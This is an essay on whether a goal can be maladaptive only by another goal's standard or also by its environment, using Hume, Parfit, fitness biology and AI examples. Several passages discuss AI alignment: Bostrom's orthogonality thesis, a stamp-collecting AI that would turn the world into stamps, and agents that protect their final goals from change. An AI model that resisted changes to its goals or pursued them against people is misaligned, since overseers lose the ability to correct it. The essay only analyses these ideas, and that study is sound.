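# Whether a goal can be maladaptive only relative to another goal, or also relative to its environment

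## What it means to call a goal maladaptive

Biologists call a trait maladaptive when it leaves an organism worse at surviving and reproducing than the available alternatives would. People also apply the word to the goals of a person, an animal or an artificial system, for at least three reasons: the goal gets in the way of something else its holder wants, it endangers the holder's survival, or it suited earlier conditions but no longer suits present ones. It is disputed whether a threat to survival or a mismatch with present conditions can make a goal maladaptive unless somebody already cares about surviving or about whatever the old conditions rewarded.

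### An argument under a blog post

The dispute came up in plain form under *You Are Not Your Values*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson on his blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson compares values with clothes. People identify with their clothes, but when they find a big stain or tear they take them off and look for others, and he thinks they should treat their values the same way. He reasons that a person existed before she held her present values, which she learned from her parents and others, who had themselves learned them from others. She can ask whether that chain of copying worked well. If she became convinced that it had not, she would have reason to think she had inherited "broken and misshapen values", and she might want better ones. Hanson believes this has happened on a large scale through "cultural drift", and he had already named the result "maladaptive" in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*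 (2024).

One reader, commenting on Overcoming Bias, objected that words such as "broken" and "harmful" are already "values talk". On this view, a critic can fault a value only by showing that it conflicts with another value the critic holds. The reader added that if a person's values are defective in a way she doesn't care about, the defect won't bother her, even if it would have before she adopted those values. Because moral argument is meant to change what people do, the reader considered an argument that cannot move her a waste of time. A further comment expressed the same attitude in terms of AI alignment. Its writer admitted to being a "misaligned mesa-optimiser" and had no wish to become aligned. A mesa-optimiser is a system that comes out of a training process with its own goals, which may differ from what the training rewarded. Here, the writer was treating evolution as the training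 process.

Another reader wrote instead that no value, taken alone, is sound or unsound, or makes more sense than any other. In this reader's view, values do damage when they are "misplaced with respect to their environment", for instance when a value that suits life in one culture spreads to places where it does not fit, or persists after the conditions it suited have changed.

In both replies, a value can be defective only relative to something else, which is another value in one reply and the surroundings in the other. Each reply also leaves a gap. The "values talk" objection shifts from the critic's values to those of the person being criticised. A doctor who calls a patient's drinking harmful relies on something the doctor values, and the remark makes sense whether or not the patient shares that value. Whether it will change the patient's behaviour is a separate matter. The reader who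 pointed to the environment wrote that values "serve better or worse" depending on context without saying what they serve, but noticed the difficulty and asked where an objective measure for ranking values could come from.

Hanson concedes part of the first objection. When the philosopher Agnes Callard made much the same point to him in *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, he agreed that people must hold some of their values constant while they question others. But he denied that this protects any particular value from being questioned.

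### Goals and standards

A goal is anything an agent tries to bring about or keep. A final goal, which some writers call a "terminal goal", is one the agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one the agent pursues because it serves another of the agent's goals.

Callard said on the podcast that she loves acquiring pretty dresses but also wants space in her bedroom. Hanson answered that buying many clothes is a strategy, not a value, so criticising it is only criticising a means. He is right if, for example, she buys dresses to look good at parties. Buying them is then an instrumental goal, and she can drop it as soon as something else achieves that aim better. If she loves acquiring dresses for its own sake, two of her final goals conflict, and, as Callard pointed out, she can't tell which to give up just by noticing the conflict.

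A standard is whatever somebody measures a goal against when calling it good, bad or maladaptive. It can be another goal, survival, or the effect for which past selection kept a trait. Hanson's word "values" is broader than "goals", since it also covers norms and markers of status, but his readers' dispute also applies to goals. They disagree about whether failing to meet a standard counts against a goal at all when nobody involved values what the standard measures.

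The human liking for sweet food is a useful example because all three complaints apply to it. Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, describe it as an if–then rule: if there is sweet food, eat it immediately. Where food was scarce, sweetness marked calorie-rich foods such as ripe fruit, and the urge led people to eat them before they were gone. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* reports that even newborns suck and make pleased faces in response to sweet tastes. It also reports that only 9% of children and 19% of adults in the United Kingdom met the official recommendation on free sugars. These are roughly the sugars that manufacturers and cooks add to food, plus those in honey, syrups and juice.

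A liking becomes a goal only when it steers what a person seeks out. It is then usually a final goal, as when people eat cake because it tastes good. A cyclist who swallows a sugar gel for energy on a climb is also seeking sugar, but as an instrumental goal.

A liking for sweet food conflicts with a person's other goals when it keeps her from having the healthy teeth and steady weight she wants. It also threatens her survival, whatever she thinks about that, because the diet it leads to can cause metabolic and cardiovascular disease. The liking helped people choose food well when sweet things were rare, but it leads them to choose badly now that shops are full of mass-produced food.

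That last description assumes that the liking stayed roughly the same while the food supply changed. *Sugar-Sweetened Beverages and Childhood Obesity* cites an updated review of trials and cohort studies that found no consistent evidence that a sugary diet makes children or adults want more sugar, although the studies differed a good deal in ages, exposures and methods. Many people think it does, and if they are right, the goal changed along with the food supply.

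### The parts of a complete judgement

"Taller" is an incomplete word. "Maria is taller" is neither true nor false until the speaker, or the conversation, supplies the person who is shorter. "Maladaptive" is incomplete too, and in more places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* draws a useful contrast here between "larger" and "better". If Simon is larger than Sal, there is nothing further to ask. Whether Sue is better than Huw depends on whether the speaker is comparing them as dancers or as musicians. Even "good dancer", as the philosopher Zoltán Szabó has argued, can rank people by different standards in different conversations. "Maladaptive" behaves like "better". Anyone who applies it to a goal has to settle five things:

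- the goal, and the alternatives with which it competes
- the standard
- the environment in which the holder pursues the goal
- the time span
- whose success counts

When biologists call something maladaptive without naming a standard, they are judging it by fitness, the expected success of an organism in surviving and reproducing in a given environment. Even that standard is too loose. In *Understanding Maladaptation by Uniting Ecological and Evolutionary Perspectives*, Brady, Bolnick and colleagues (2019) decline to offer a single definition of maladaptation and instead ask researchers to state their working definition, what they are measuring, and the scales of time and space. These choices can change whether an animal counts as maladapted. For example, wood frogs from ponds beside salted roads perform poorly wherever researchers test them, in salty water or fresh, yet the roadside ponds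 are full of frogs. A biologist who compares them with other wood frogs will call them maladapted, but one who asks only whether their numbers are holding up will not.

A claim that a goal is maladaptive needs to specify the environment and the time span, as a butterfly in California's Sierra Nevada illustrates. Singer and Parmesan (2019), in *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host*, followed populations of Edith's checkerspot whose females traditionally laid their eggs on *Pedicularis*, a long-lived plant. Avoiding *Collinsia*, a small annual, was adaptive because it usually withered before the caterpillars had fed enough to go dormant. From about 1967, loggers cleared patches of the forest. The felling killed the *Pedicularis* in those patches, and the fires that the loggers set afterwards made the *Collinsia* there live longer. Eggs laid on *Collinsia*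 in a clearing now did better than eggs laid on *Pedicularis* among the trees, but in the uncut forest next to the clearing, *Collinsia* was still as bad a choice as before. About twenty years later, the vegetation had changed again and the butterflies in the clearings had died out. An egg-laying preference is a goal only in a thin sense, but whether a goal in a fuller sense is maladaptive also depends on where and when it is pursued.

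The taste for *Collinsia* spread among these butterflies, but a preference can also go from good to bad without changing. Brady, Bolnick and colleagues (2019), in *Causes of maladaptation*, use archery to explain the distinction. An arrow can miss because the archer's aim is off or because somebody has moved the target.

Whether something counts as maladaptive depends on the alternatives it is compared with as much as on the place. The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher held that an organism is adapted to a situation only in so far as one can imagine slightly different forms that would do less well there. Singer and Parmesan apply a stricter test to maladaptation, calling an organism maladapted when one can actually find other forms of the same species that do better in that environment. After the local butterflies had abandoned the clearings, they compared them with butterflies brought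 in from a population adapted to *Collinsia*, and the newcomers' eggs had the best prospects of all in those clearings. For a human goal, the difference between imagined and real alternatives can be large. Almost everybody's liking for sweets is maladaptive compared with that of an imaginary eater who craves exactly as much sugar as is good for her, but a given person's liking may be ordinary compared with that of her actual neighbours.

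Another question is whose success counts. Under another of Hanson's posts on Overcoming Bias, a reader asked by what criterion anyone could call a culture's values maladaptive, and assumed that in biology the criterion is the reproductive success of the species. Another commenter objected that most evolutionary biologists reject this, and that many adaptations help an individual reproduce at the species' expense, giving combat between male Irish elk as an example. A reply apparently from Hanson referred instead to the family line, saying that without adaptive behaviour "your lineage soon ceases to exist". A goal can easily help one of these three succeed while harming another.

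Opposite verdicts on a liking for sweet food can both be true when each specifies an environment, a time span and a standard. In a city with cheap sugar, a strong liking for sweets is probably worse for the eater's health over forty years than a mild one. Among foragers in a lean season, a strong liking is probably better for the eater's survival over a few weeks. Specifying these details does not show which standard a person ought to use, or whether she has any reason to mind a bad result by a standard she does not share. Hanson's readers would still disagree about those questions.

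### Words that are easy to confuse with it

An agent is ineffective when it fails to achieve its goal, like a toddler who wants the biscuits on the top shelf but cannot reach them. An adult who eats as many biscuits as she likes every evening has the same goal and fully achieves it, but achieving it harms her health.

Economists mostly use "irrational" to mean inconsistent, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer discusses work by Alex Kacelnik and his co-authors on animals that sometimes choose an option yielding less food to check whether their surroundings have changed. These choices look inconsistent but are adaptive. Consistent preferences can also be maladaptive, as when a man always ranks sugar above everything else and eats it until it kills him.

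A goal can also harm others while serving its holder well. A soft-drink company that wants to sell more sugar can prosper for decades while damaging its customers' health, and the goal is not maladaptive if judged by the company's profits.

Being maladaptive is different from being morally bad. A woman who vows celibacy to spend her life nursing the sick will have no children. A biologist who counts only the woman's own offspring has to call her goal maladaptive, but hardly anyone would call it wicked. A warlord who takes land and women by force may leave more descendants than any of his neighbours, which would make his goal adaptive by the same measure.

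## The case that a final goal can be judged only by another goal

The reader who told Hanson that "broken" is already values talk was relying on an argument with a long history in philosophy. Written out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. To call a goal maladaptive is to evaluate it.
2. An evaluation needs a standard.
3. Facts alone do not supply a standard.
4. Only goals can be standards.
5. A final goal has no further goal above it in the same agent.
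6. Therefore, a critic can fault a final goal only from another goal, which may be a different final goal of the same agent or a goal of someone else.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, because "maladaptive" is incomplete until a speaker names a standard. The fifth follows from the meaning of "final goal". The argument depends mostly on the claims that facts supply no standard and that only goals can be standards.

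### Hume on reason and passion

The classic source is *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume held that we can use reasoning only to find out how ideas are related and what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market, and the total would not move him if he wanted nothing. Hume also argued that passions, his word for desires and emotions, cannot be false, because they are not copies of anything, as beliefs are, and so cannot fail to match what they copy. A man's anger represents the world no more than his thirst does, or his being "more than five foot high".

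Hume allowed only two grounds for calling a passion unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or it may lead someone to choose means that will not achieve the end. In both cases he blamed the belief rather than the passion. Someone who longs for a fruit because they think it is delicious stops longing for it once they are convinced it isn't. Where there is no such mistake, Hume thought it was not contrary to reason even to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger.

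Hume argues that what people call a conflict between reason and passion is a conflict between two passions, because only a contrary impulse can hold an impulse back. Some desires, such as benevolence, kindness to children and the love of life, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. Suppose a man puts down his third slice of cake because he wants to live to see his grandchildren grow up. He may think that reason stopped him, but Hume would credit the man's love of life and of his family. On this view, if someone loves life, a danger to life does count against eating the cake.

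Hume's argument supports the third step better than the fourth. If he is right, no desire is false, and no belief motivates anyone without a desire. But a doctor who calls a craving maladaptive is not claiming that it is false, and she need not expect the word to motivate the patient.

### The stamp collector

Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, applied similar reasoning to machines that share no human desires. He imagined an AI whose only final goal is to collect stamps, and who predicts and plans well enough to turn the whole world into stamps. Some viewers objected that anything so single-minded would be stupid.

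Miles answered with another point of Hume's, that no statement about what somebody ought to do follows from statements of fact alone. "It's snowing, so you ought to put on a coat" relies on the fact that cold can kill, but also on the unstated premise that you ought to stay alive. Someone who has just left a sauna and wants to cool down may sensibly go without the coat. Miles uses "intelligence" to mean skill at working out what the world is like and what would happen if one did this or that. An instrumental goal can be stupid because it may fail to serve the final goal behind it. Final goals "can't be stupid", he concluded, because there is nothing to judge them against. Stamp collecting looks stupid to people because it would be a stupid way of getting what people want, and human pursuits would look just as stupid to the stamp collector because they produce so few stamps.

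His example supports a slightly weaker conclusion. The stamp collector's goal can be judged against the goals of the people the machine is about to turn into stamps, and by those it is catastrophic. He does show that the machine need not be making any error of reasoning. That rules out "stupid" in his sense, but leaves open whether the goal is maladaptive.

### What the orthogonality thesis does and does not imply

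In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the idea that Miles was defending. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A highly intelligent machine could therefore have as its only final goal counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

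The thesis is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom added that giving a very intelligent machine a particular goal might still be hard in practice, and he expected minds produced by evolution to care about things like food, injury and offspring. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis because it holds that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may well be true of organisms, but it does not show that nobody could build an intelligent machine whose final goal is to count grains of sand. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws the modest lesson from the thesis that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

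Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", and defends a narrower one. Highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is not too complicated to use and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He points out that an opponent has to believe that, for some goal, a human society desperate to build an efficient machine with that goal would be bound to fail, even with a million years and vast resources.

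The orthogonality thesis allows that some final goals are better than others, though people sometimes think it rules this out. Bostrom wrote about intelligence rather than rationality because some philosophers, such as Derek Parfit (1984) in *Reasons and Persons*, believe that certain preferences are irrational in themselves. Bostrom left open whether Parfit was right. He argued that even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to understand them. Somebody who accepts the thesis can therefore still think that the sand-counter has a terrible goal, but she can't expect the machine to recognize this as it becomes more intelligent.

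### Where the environment already counts

Miles also imagined someone who wants to visit a distant town and decides to look for a pogo stick. This is a bad idea if the person just wants to get there, but it may be a good one if the person wants to have fun. The same instrumental goal is good or bad depending on the final goal it serves.

Whether an instrumental goal is maladaptive depends just as much on the environment, which can change whether the goal helps the agent get what she finally wants. Looking for a railway station is a sensible goal for the traveller while trains run to the town. If a bus service replaces the trains, she should look for the bus stop instead, though she wants to visit the town as much as before. If the town were 300 metres away along a smooth pavement, even the pogo stick would do. The six-step argument is consistent with this, because a goal that no longer helps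 is a poor choice of means, which is one of Hume's two grounds for criticism.

The reader who complained to Hanson of values "misplaced with respect to their environment" was therefore right about many values, since people hold them partly as means. The philosopher Karin Edvardsson Björnberg (2009), in *What Relations Can Hold Among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?*, notes that a person can adopt a goal as a means and also value it for its own sake. For example, a farmer may keep bees both to pollinate his orchard and because he loves them. If he sells the orchard, a critic can point out that he no longer needs the bees for pollination, and the farmer can agree but still keep them because he loves them.

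### Two final goals in one agent

When two final goals conflict, as Callard's love of dresses and her wish for bedroom space did, each gets in the way of the other, so the conflict alone doesn't show which to call maladaptive.

Whether goals conflict also depends on more than the goals themselves. Edvardsson Björnberg defines two goals as conflicting when what an agent does to achieve one makes the other harder to achieve, and she finds that most real conflicts depend on circumstances. A man can't buy a lavish couch and pay next month's rent because he is short of money. A Catholic cardinal can't marry because his church's rules forbid it. Nobody can be drunk all day and become a skilful violinist because of the limits of the human body. It is rare for a person's goals to contradict each other whatever the circumstances. Such contradictions are more common between agents. For example, one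 Swedish authority wanted to cool food-handling rooms from 8°C to 4°C to keep the food safe, while another wanted to warm them to 12°C for the workers' sake.

Even whether one final goal counts against another therefore depends partly on the environment. If the man with the couch gets a pay rise, his two goals no longer conflict, though neither has changed.

Calling one of several conflicting goals maladaptive requires a way to weigh them. Parfit describes a simple method, though he does not accept it as the whole truth. It ranks actions by how well they fulfil the agent's present desires, ignoring desires for mere means and giving stronger desires more weight. Several weaker desires can together outweigh the strongest one. Suppose a woman gives her love of acquiring dresses a weight of 5, her wish for a tidy bedroom 3, and her wish to paint in that room 3, but the dresses would fill it.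 The method favours stopping, because buying more dresses satisfies a desire with a weight of 5, while stopping satisfies two with a combined weight of 6. Her love of acquiring dresses would still outweigh either of the other desires alone. If she had a spare room, she could satisfy all three, for a total of 11, and the method would give her no reason to drop any of them.

This method relies on the strength of desires, which is a problem in the cases where people most want to call a goal maladaptive. A compulsive gambler's desire to bet may be stronger than all his other desires combined, and the method then favours betting. He might reply that he wishes he did not have the desire, and Parfit mentions theories that give no weight to such desires. But this gives the wish to be rid of a desire more weight than its strength justifies, and he needs a reason for that too.

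*Terminal Bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests another measure, which is to place values and biases on one continuum according to how much each sabotages the rest. Its author had noticed people defending risk aversion, which he regarded as a bias, as one of their basic values. A commenter objected that love would count as a bias by this test, since he had made career sacrifices for love and didn't regret them. The author answered that every value takes time and energy, but anger and risk aversion also damage a person's ability to decide how to use them. The distinction is useful. A passion for dresses costs money, but a craving that stops its owner thinking about money at all is worse for nearly everything else she wants. The commenter was also right that the proposal settles few real cases without a way to calculate the damage.

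Sometimes no weighting of goals will produce a compromise. A council with enough money for either a football field or an ice rink can't build half of each. Edvardsson Björnberg calls such conflicts "hard", and suggests that a set of goals may be coherent enough to act on if the agent has principles for deciding which goal comes first. This is a problem for the claim that goals can be judged only by other goals. If the council's principle is one of its goals, the council still has to decide how to rank it against the others, and if it isn't, the council is judging its goals by something other than a goal.

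A person may also reasonably leave a conflict between goals unresolved. Edvardsson Björnberg points out that people often can't know in advance whether their goals will clash, and that the surest way to avoid clashes would be to commit to very little. In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Simon Feldman and Allan Hazlett go further. They defend ambivalence, which they understand as unresolved inconsistent desire, against the ideal of inner harmony, and describe a case in which they think ambivalence is appropriate. If they are right, two final goals can obstruct each other for years without this meaning that the person should drop either one.

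### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Parfit invented a man to test the view that a desire can be criticized only when it involves a mistaken belief. The man cares equally about all his future pleasures and pains, except that he never cares about those that will fall on a Tuesday. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. He chooses a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. He knows that it will hurt more, that he himself will suffer, and that Tuesday is only a name on the calendar. Hume's two grounds for criticism don't apply to him. Parfit still thought the man was making a mistake: "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

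A defender of the six steps can reply that another goal does count against the man's choice, because on Tuesday he will want the pain to stop. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes and answers a discussion by the philosopher Sharon Street, who noticed that the man's goals on Monday then conflict with his goals on Tuesday. She therefore also considered a character called Indy, who doesn't mind his pain even on Tuesdays, much as a Buddhist monk might detach himself from the pain of hot coals. Indy's later self doesn't object to his choice, and Indy doesn't seem obviously irrational.

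*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that Indy may hardly suffer on Tuesdays, in which case he has the ordinary preference for pain that doesn't bother him over pain that does. It tests this by having Indy choose between intense suffering on a Tuesday and moderate suffering on a Wednesday. On the Tuesday, a machine will make him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain. If he chooses the Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

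In *Parfit's Ethics*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2021) separates two complaints about such a person. The first is that he draws an arbitrary line between pains that feel the same. A follower of Hume can accept this complaint, since it criticizes how the man's desires fit together and not any single desire. But the man could meet it by ceasing to care about any of his future agony, whatever day it falls on. His desires would then be consistent, and he would be worse off. Chappell concludes that the deeper complaint is that the man fails to care about agony, whatever else he cares about. Parfit later developed this into his Agony Argument, which holds that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, and that theories that derive all reasons from present desires cannot explain why.

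David Sobel, in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, accepts that people have such reasons but thinks a theory based on desires can explain them. The man will intensely dislike the agony when it comes. Sobel argues that disliking a sensation may well be a kind of desire, and an unusually trustworthy kind, because a person feeling the sensation knows exactly what it is like. He also offers a principle, which Chappell discusses, that if someone will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to help bring it about. The dislike the man will feel on Tuesday would then give him a reason on Monday against his plan.

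That reply still judges the man by his own desires, but it relies on a principle that makes Tuesday's reasons count on Monday. On Monday he has no desire to follow that principle, so its authority has to come from something other than his present goals. Chappell adds that, if desires give reasons merely because people have them, a future desire to be in agony without enjoying it would count as much as an equally strong desire to avoid it.

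All of this rests on intuitions about an imaginary man. Parfit anticipated this objection and compared him with real people, many of whom care less about a pain the further off it is, and will accept a worse one later to avoid a milder one this afternoon. Parfit did not extend his criticism to likings. He loved cold showers, which other people hate, and thought neither attitude irrational. He also thought that wanting to eat something because one likes the taste can't be irrational. His criticism therefore doesn't apply to the liking for sweet food, though it does apply to ignoring next year's toothache merely because it is next year's.

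### Goals that fail on their own terms

An unattainable goal is a different test. Armstrong mentions an agent that wants to disprove *modus ponens* while staying within classical logic. *Modus ponens* is the rule that lets anyone who accepts "if A, then B" and "A" conclude "B", and no such disproof can exist if classical logic is consistent. Armstrong sees nothing to stop an intelligent agent from having this goal. The agent would soon realise that the task amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

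An agent can have such a goal, but it may still be a poor one to have. Edvardsson Björnberg holds that a goal works well only if the agent can reach it or at least get closer to it, because agents set goals to achieve them. She likens goals to intentions. It would be odd for a woman to say that she intends to visit the city hall tonight but can't, though she could say that she would love to but can't.

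Here a critic can fault a final goal without mentioning any other goal, and the environment can make the difference. A sailor who landed on Mauritius in 1600 and wanted only to see a live dodo had a good chance of seeing one. Someone with the same aim today has no chance, because dodos are extinct. The standard is the goal itself, so the conclusion of the six steps should be amended slightly to say that a critic can fault a final goal only by the standard of some goal, which may be that same goal. If seeing a live dodo is all that someone wants, though, giving up the search will not get her anything else she wants. The years she spends on the search count against it only if she would have liked to spend them on something else.

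Bostrom made an exception to the orthogonality thesis for a mind that can change itself and urgently wants to be stupid, since it may not stay intelligent for long. Lincoln Cannon (2012), in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, thinks Bostrom was wrong to call such constraints on an intelligent agent's goals weak. Cannon argues that an agent can also undermine itself by changing its surroundings, and that countless purposes would lead it to do so.

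This is a good reason to expect few intelligent agents with that goal, but the agent gets exactly what it wanted. Its lost intelligence is a loss only by the standard of some goal that intelligence would have served, and the agent may have had no such goal. A goal can be fully achieved even if it soon disappears along with the mind that held it. The woman who wants above all to be carefree, and checks every hour whether she is, has a worse problem, because pursuing her goal keeps her from reaching it. She can see this without considering anything else she values.

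An agent can even have reason to replace a final goal that is going well. Miles doubts this, saying that if an agent rationally wants to change a goal, it wasn't a final goal in the first place. Bostrom agrees that agents will usually protect their final goals, because an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about, but he describes exceptions. A trader whose partners can see what she wants may get better deals if she comes to value keeping her promises for its own sake. An artificial agent might delete part of its goals because storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. In both cases the agent judges having a final goal as a means to getting what it wants. The trader's change also depends on her surroundings, since it gains her nothing if her partners can't tell what she values.

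### Whether only goals can be standards

The man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays is a serious problem for the argument only if something besides a goal can count against his indifference. Parfit thought something could. Hume held that reasoning deals only with beliefs, which are true or false, but Parfit argued that people also have reasons for acting. On Parfit's view, a desire is never false, but it can be criticized because nothing about its object is worth wanting.

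Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, developed this into a contrast between two kinds of theory. On desire-based theories, all reasons for acting come from what the agent wants, or would want if she knew the facts and thought them over. Value-based theories hold that reasons come from facts that make something worth achieving. For example, if a woman sees an injured cyclist, a value-based theory implies that his injury gives her a reason both to help and to want to help, even if she has no wish to. Both kinds of theory usually imply that people have some reason to pursue what they want, because what they want is usually worth having in some way. But people often prefer the thing less worth having, so the theories often differ on what someone has most reason to do. Their deepest difference is over whether there are reasons for having one final goal rather than another. Parfit thought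 that there are, and that desire-based theories can't account for them.

If Parfit is right, the fourth step is false, and so is the third if the reasons he believes in count as facts. His view requires values that hold whatever anyone wants, and the philosopher J. L. Mackie objected that such values would be unlike anything else in the universe. Parfit answered that they are no more in the universe than numbers are, and that people can know them by careful thought, as they know that two and two make four. Chappell, who sides with Parfit, is unsure whether this position is coherent and what theoretical drawbacks it has.

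Defenders of the fourth step also face a difficulty. If facts alone supply no standard, it is not obvious why the fact that a machine wants stamps should supply one. Chappell puts the question in terms of reasons, asking why anyone would have a reason to pursue an end that she has no reason to want. A defender can answer that to want stamps is already to treat outcomes with more stamps as better, so a goal, unlike a piece of evidence, comes with a standard. That seems right, but it does not show that only goals can be standards.

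The fourth step also depends on what "standard" means. If a standard must give the holder of a goal a reason to change it, Parfit and the followers of Hume disagree about the step. If a standard need only let a person rank goals as better or worse, the step is false. A judge at a dog show can score terriers against a breed description that she thinks is ridiculous. A determined defender of the step could still trace her scores back to a goal, because whoever wrote the description had a purpose in mind. That is harder to do with fitness, because a biologist can rank butterflies by it whether or not anyone wants there to be more of them.

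## Survival and reproduction as a standard for goals

Fitness is the most promising example of a standard that is nobody's goal. It also depends on the environment, because an organism always survives and reproduces in some particular place. But "survival" can mean that of an animal, its descendants or its whole group.

### What fitness measures

Fitness is expected success, which can differ from actual success. If lightning kills a healthy young deer the day before the mating season, the deer leaves no offspring, but it was no less fit than the rest of the herd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains that biologists need this distinction to answer an old charge against Darwin, that "the fittest survive" is an empty claim because "the fittest" just means whichever organisms survive and breed. Most philosophers of biology reply that fitness is a tendency, as fragility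 is. An organism may tend to leave many offspring in its environment but leave none through bad luck, just as a fragile glass may never break.

Luck matters a good deal when a trait is new. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculation by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. Suppose a mutation raises the expected number of surviving offspring by a small fraction *s*. If offspring numbers vary at random in the usual way, the mutation's chance of becoming established is only about 2*s*. With an advantage of 12.5%, it dies out about three times in four. An inherited drive that disappeared was therefore not necessarily worse than the drives that remain.

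Absolute fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring an individual leaves over one complete life cycle. Relative fitness compares that number with the expected number for others in the same population. Suppose, for illustration, that each offspring has one parent, and that animals with a strong liking for sweet food leave 0.9 surviving offspring each while animals with a mild liking leave 0.6. If half the animals have the strong liking, the average is 0.75. A type's share of the next generation is its present share times its fitness divided by the average, so the share with the strong liking rises from 50% to 60%. The strong liking has the higher relative fitness, but the population has shrunk by a quarter and will die out if nothing changes.

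Smith and colleagues point out that a model built on relative fitness alone cannot show this decline. The modeller sets the population size separately, so it stays the same however badly the animals do. Relative fitness also cannot show whether the animals in one valley are doing better than those in the next.

Even absolute fitness, counted as offspring per lifetime, leaves out how fast a population can grow. Suppose one kind of plant produces new plants at a rate of 0.2 a year and dies at a rate of 0.1, while another produces them at 0.4 and dies at 0.2. Both leave two offspring in an average lifetime, so they count as equally fit, but with room to grow, the second kind increases twice as fast. If a fire kills most of the plants, the second kind will take over more of the empty ground.

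An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised fitness in the past, whereas a trait is adaptive if it raises fitness now. The human liking for sweet food is very probably an adaptation, even in a city where it ruins people's health. Biologists call such cases mismatches. A new mutation or a useful habit that someone has just learned can't be an adaptation, since selection has had no time to act on it, but it may well be adaptive. So a goal's origin doesn't settle whether it is maladaptive.

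### Whose survival counts

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), wanted to define survival in terms that an observer could check. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he remarked that the difference between a live horse and a dead one is obvious but still needs an objective definition.

His definition relies on what he called essential variables. An animal survives as long as these variables stay within their limits, and its behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them there. Systolic blood pressure is an essential variable because a man will soon die if his drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one does him no harm. An observer can identify a species' essential variables by seeing which disturbances fade and which grow until the animal turns into something very different.

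Ashby rejected the idea that behaviour is adaptive when the animal responds "correctly" to a stimulus, because he thought "correctly" could only mean whatever the experimenter believed the animal ought to do. Hanson's reader objected to the word "broken" for the same reason. Ashby's own definition avoids this problem because experimenters who disagree about how a cat should behave can still agree on its skin temperature.

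Ashby counted an older cat's behaviour near a fire as adapted and an inexperienced kitten's as not. A kitten that has never seen a fire may walk into it, or may sit so far away that it stays cold. The older cat moves closer as the fire dies down and backs away when it flares up, which keeps its skin at a comfortable temperature. Ashby also noted that the body's own defences work only in certain surroundings. Sweating cools an animal only if the air can take up more water, and flushing of the skin cools it only if the air is cool.

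Appetite also helps keep blood glucose within a safe range, which Ashby put at roughly 0.06% to 0.18%. When the level falls, a person gets hungry and eats, and it rises again. If a healthy person drinks 100 grams of glucose in water, the level rises and comes back down, but in someone with diabetes it climbs much higher. The same desire for a very sweet drink can therefore be harmless in one body and dangerous in another, even if the two people live in the same house.

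Ashby meant his definition mainly for simpler creatures. He asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes, and admitted that the question was hard. He also left out behaviour that serves reproduction, an omission that makes a large difference, as honeybees show.

When a honeybee worker stings a mammal to defend the nest, the barbs on her sting catch in its skin, and she dies from tearing herself free. Hardly any urge could be more maladaptive by Ashby's definition. But stinging makes almost no difference to how many offspring she has, because workers normally have almost none. The queen is usually her mother, and some of the young she defends will become queens and males that carry many of the same genes as she does, so the urge to sting can spread through them.

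The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave a rule for such cases. An inherited tendency to help relatives can spread if the number of extra offspring the relatives raise, multiplied by how closely the relatives are related to the helper, exceeds the number of offspring the helper gives up. A worker bee gives up very few offspring. Smith and colleagues recommend treating births and deaths as things that happen to organisms, and what selection favours in the long run as a property of genetic lineages. On that approach, the bee's death is a loss to her, but her urge to sting may still be fit.

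A trait can improve an animal's chances of reproducing while reducing its chances of survival. In the streams of Trinidad, female guppies tend to prefer males with bright orange spots, but predatory fish also see these males more easily. A male that shows off his colours in open water risks his life and improves his chances of mating. The risk is small where there are few predators, but where there are many, a duller male that hides more may leave more young. The urge to display is maladaptive in both kinds of stream if the standard is survival alone, but if the standard is the expected number of young, whether it is maladaptive depends on how many predators the stream has.

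A trait that benefits an individual guppy may also harm the group. If all the males become more conspicuous, none gains an advantage over the others in attracting females, and predators catch more of them. The population may easily survive these losses because the females bear the young, but the extra deaths bring it no benefit.

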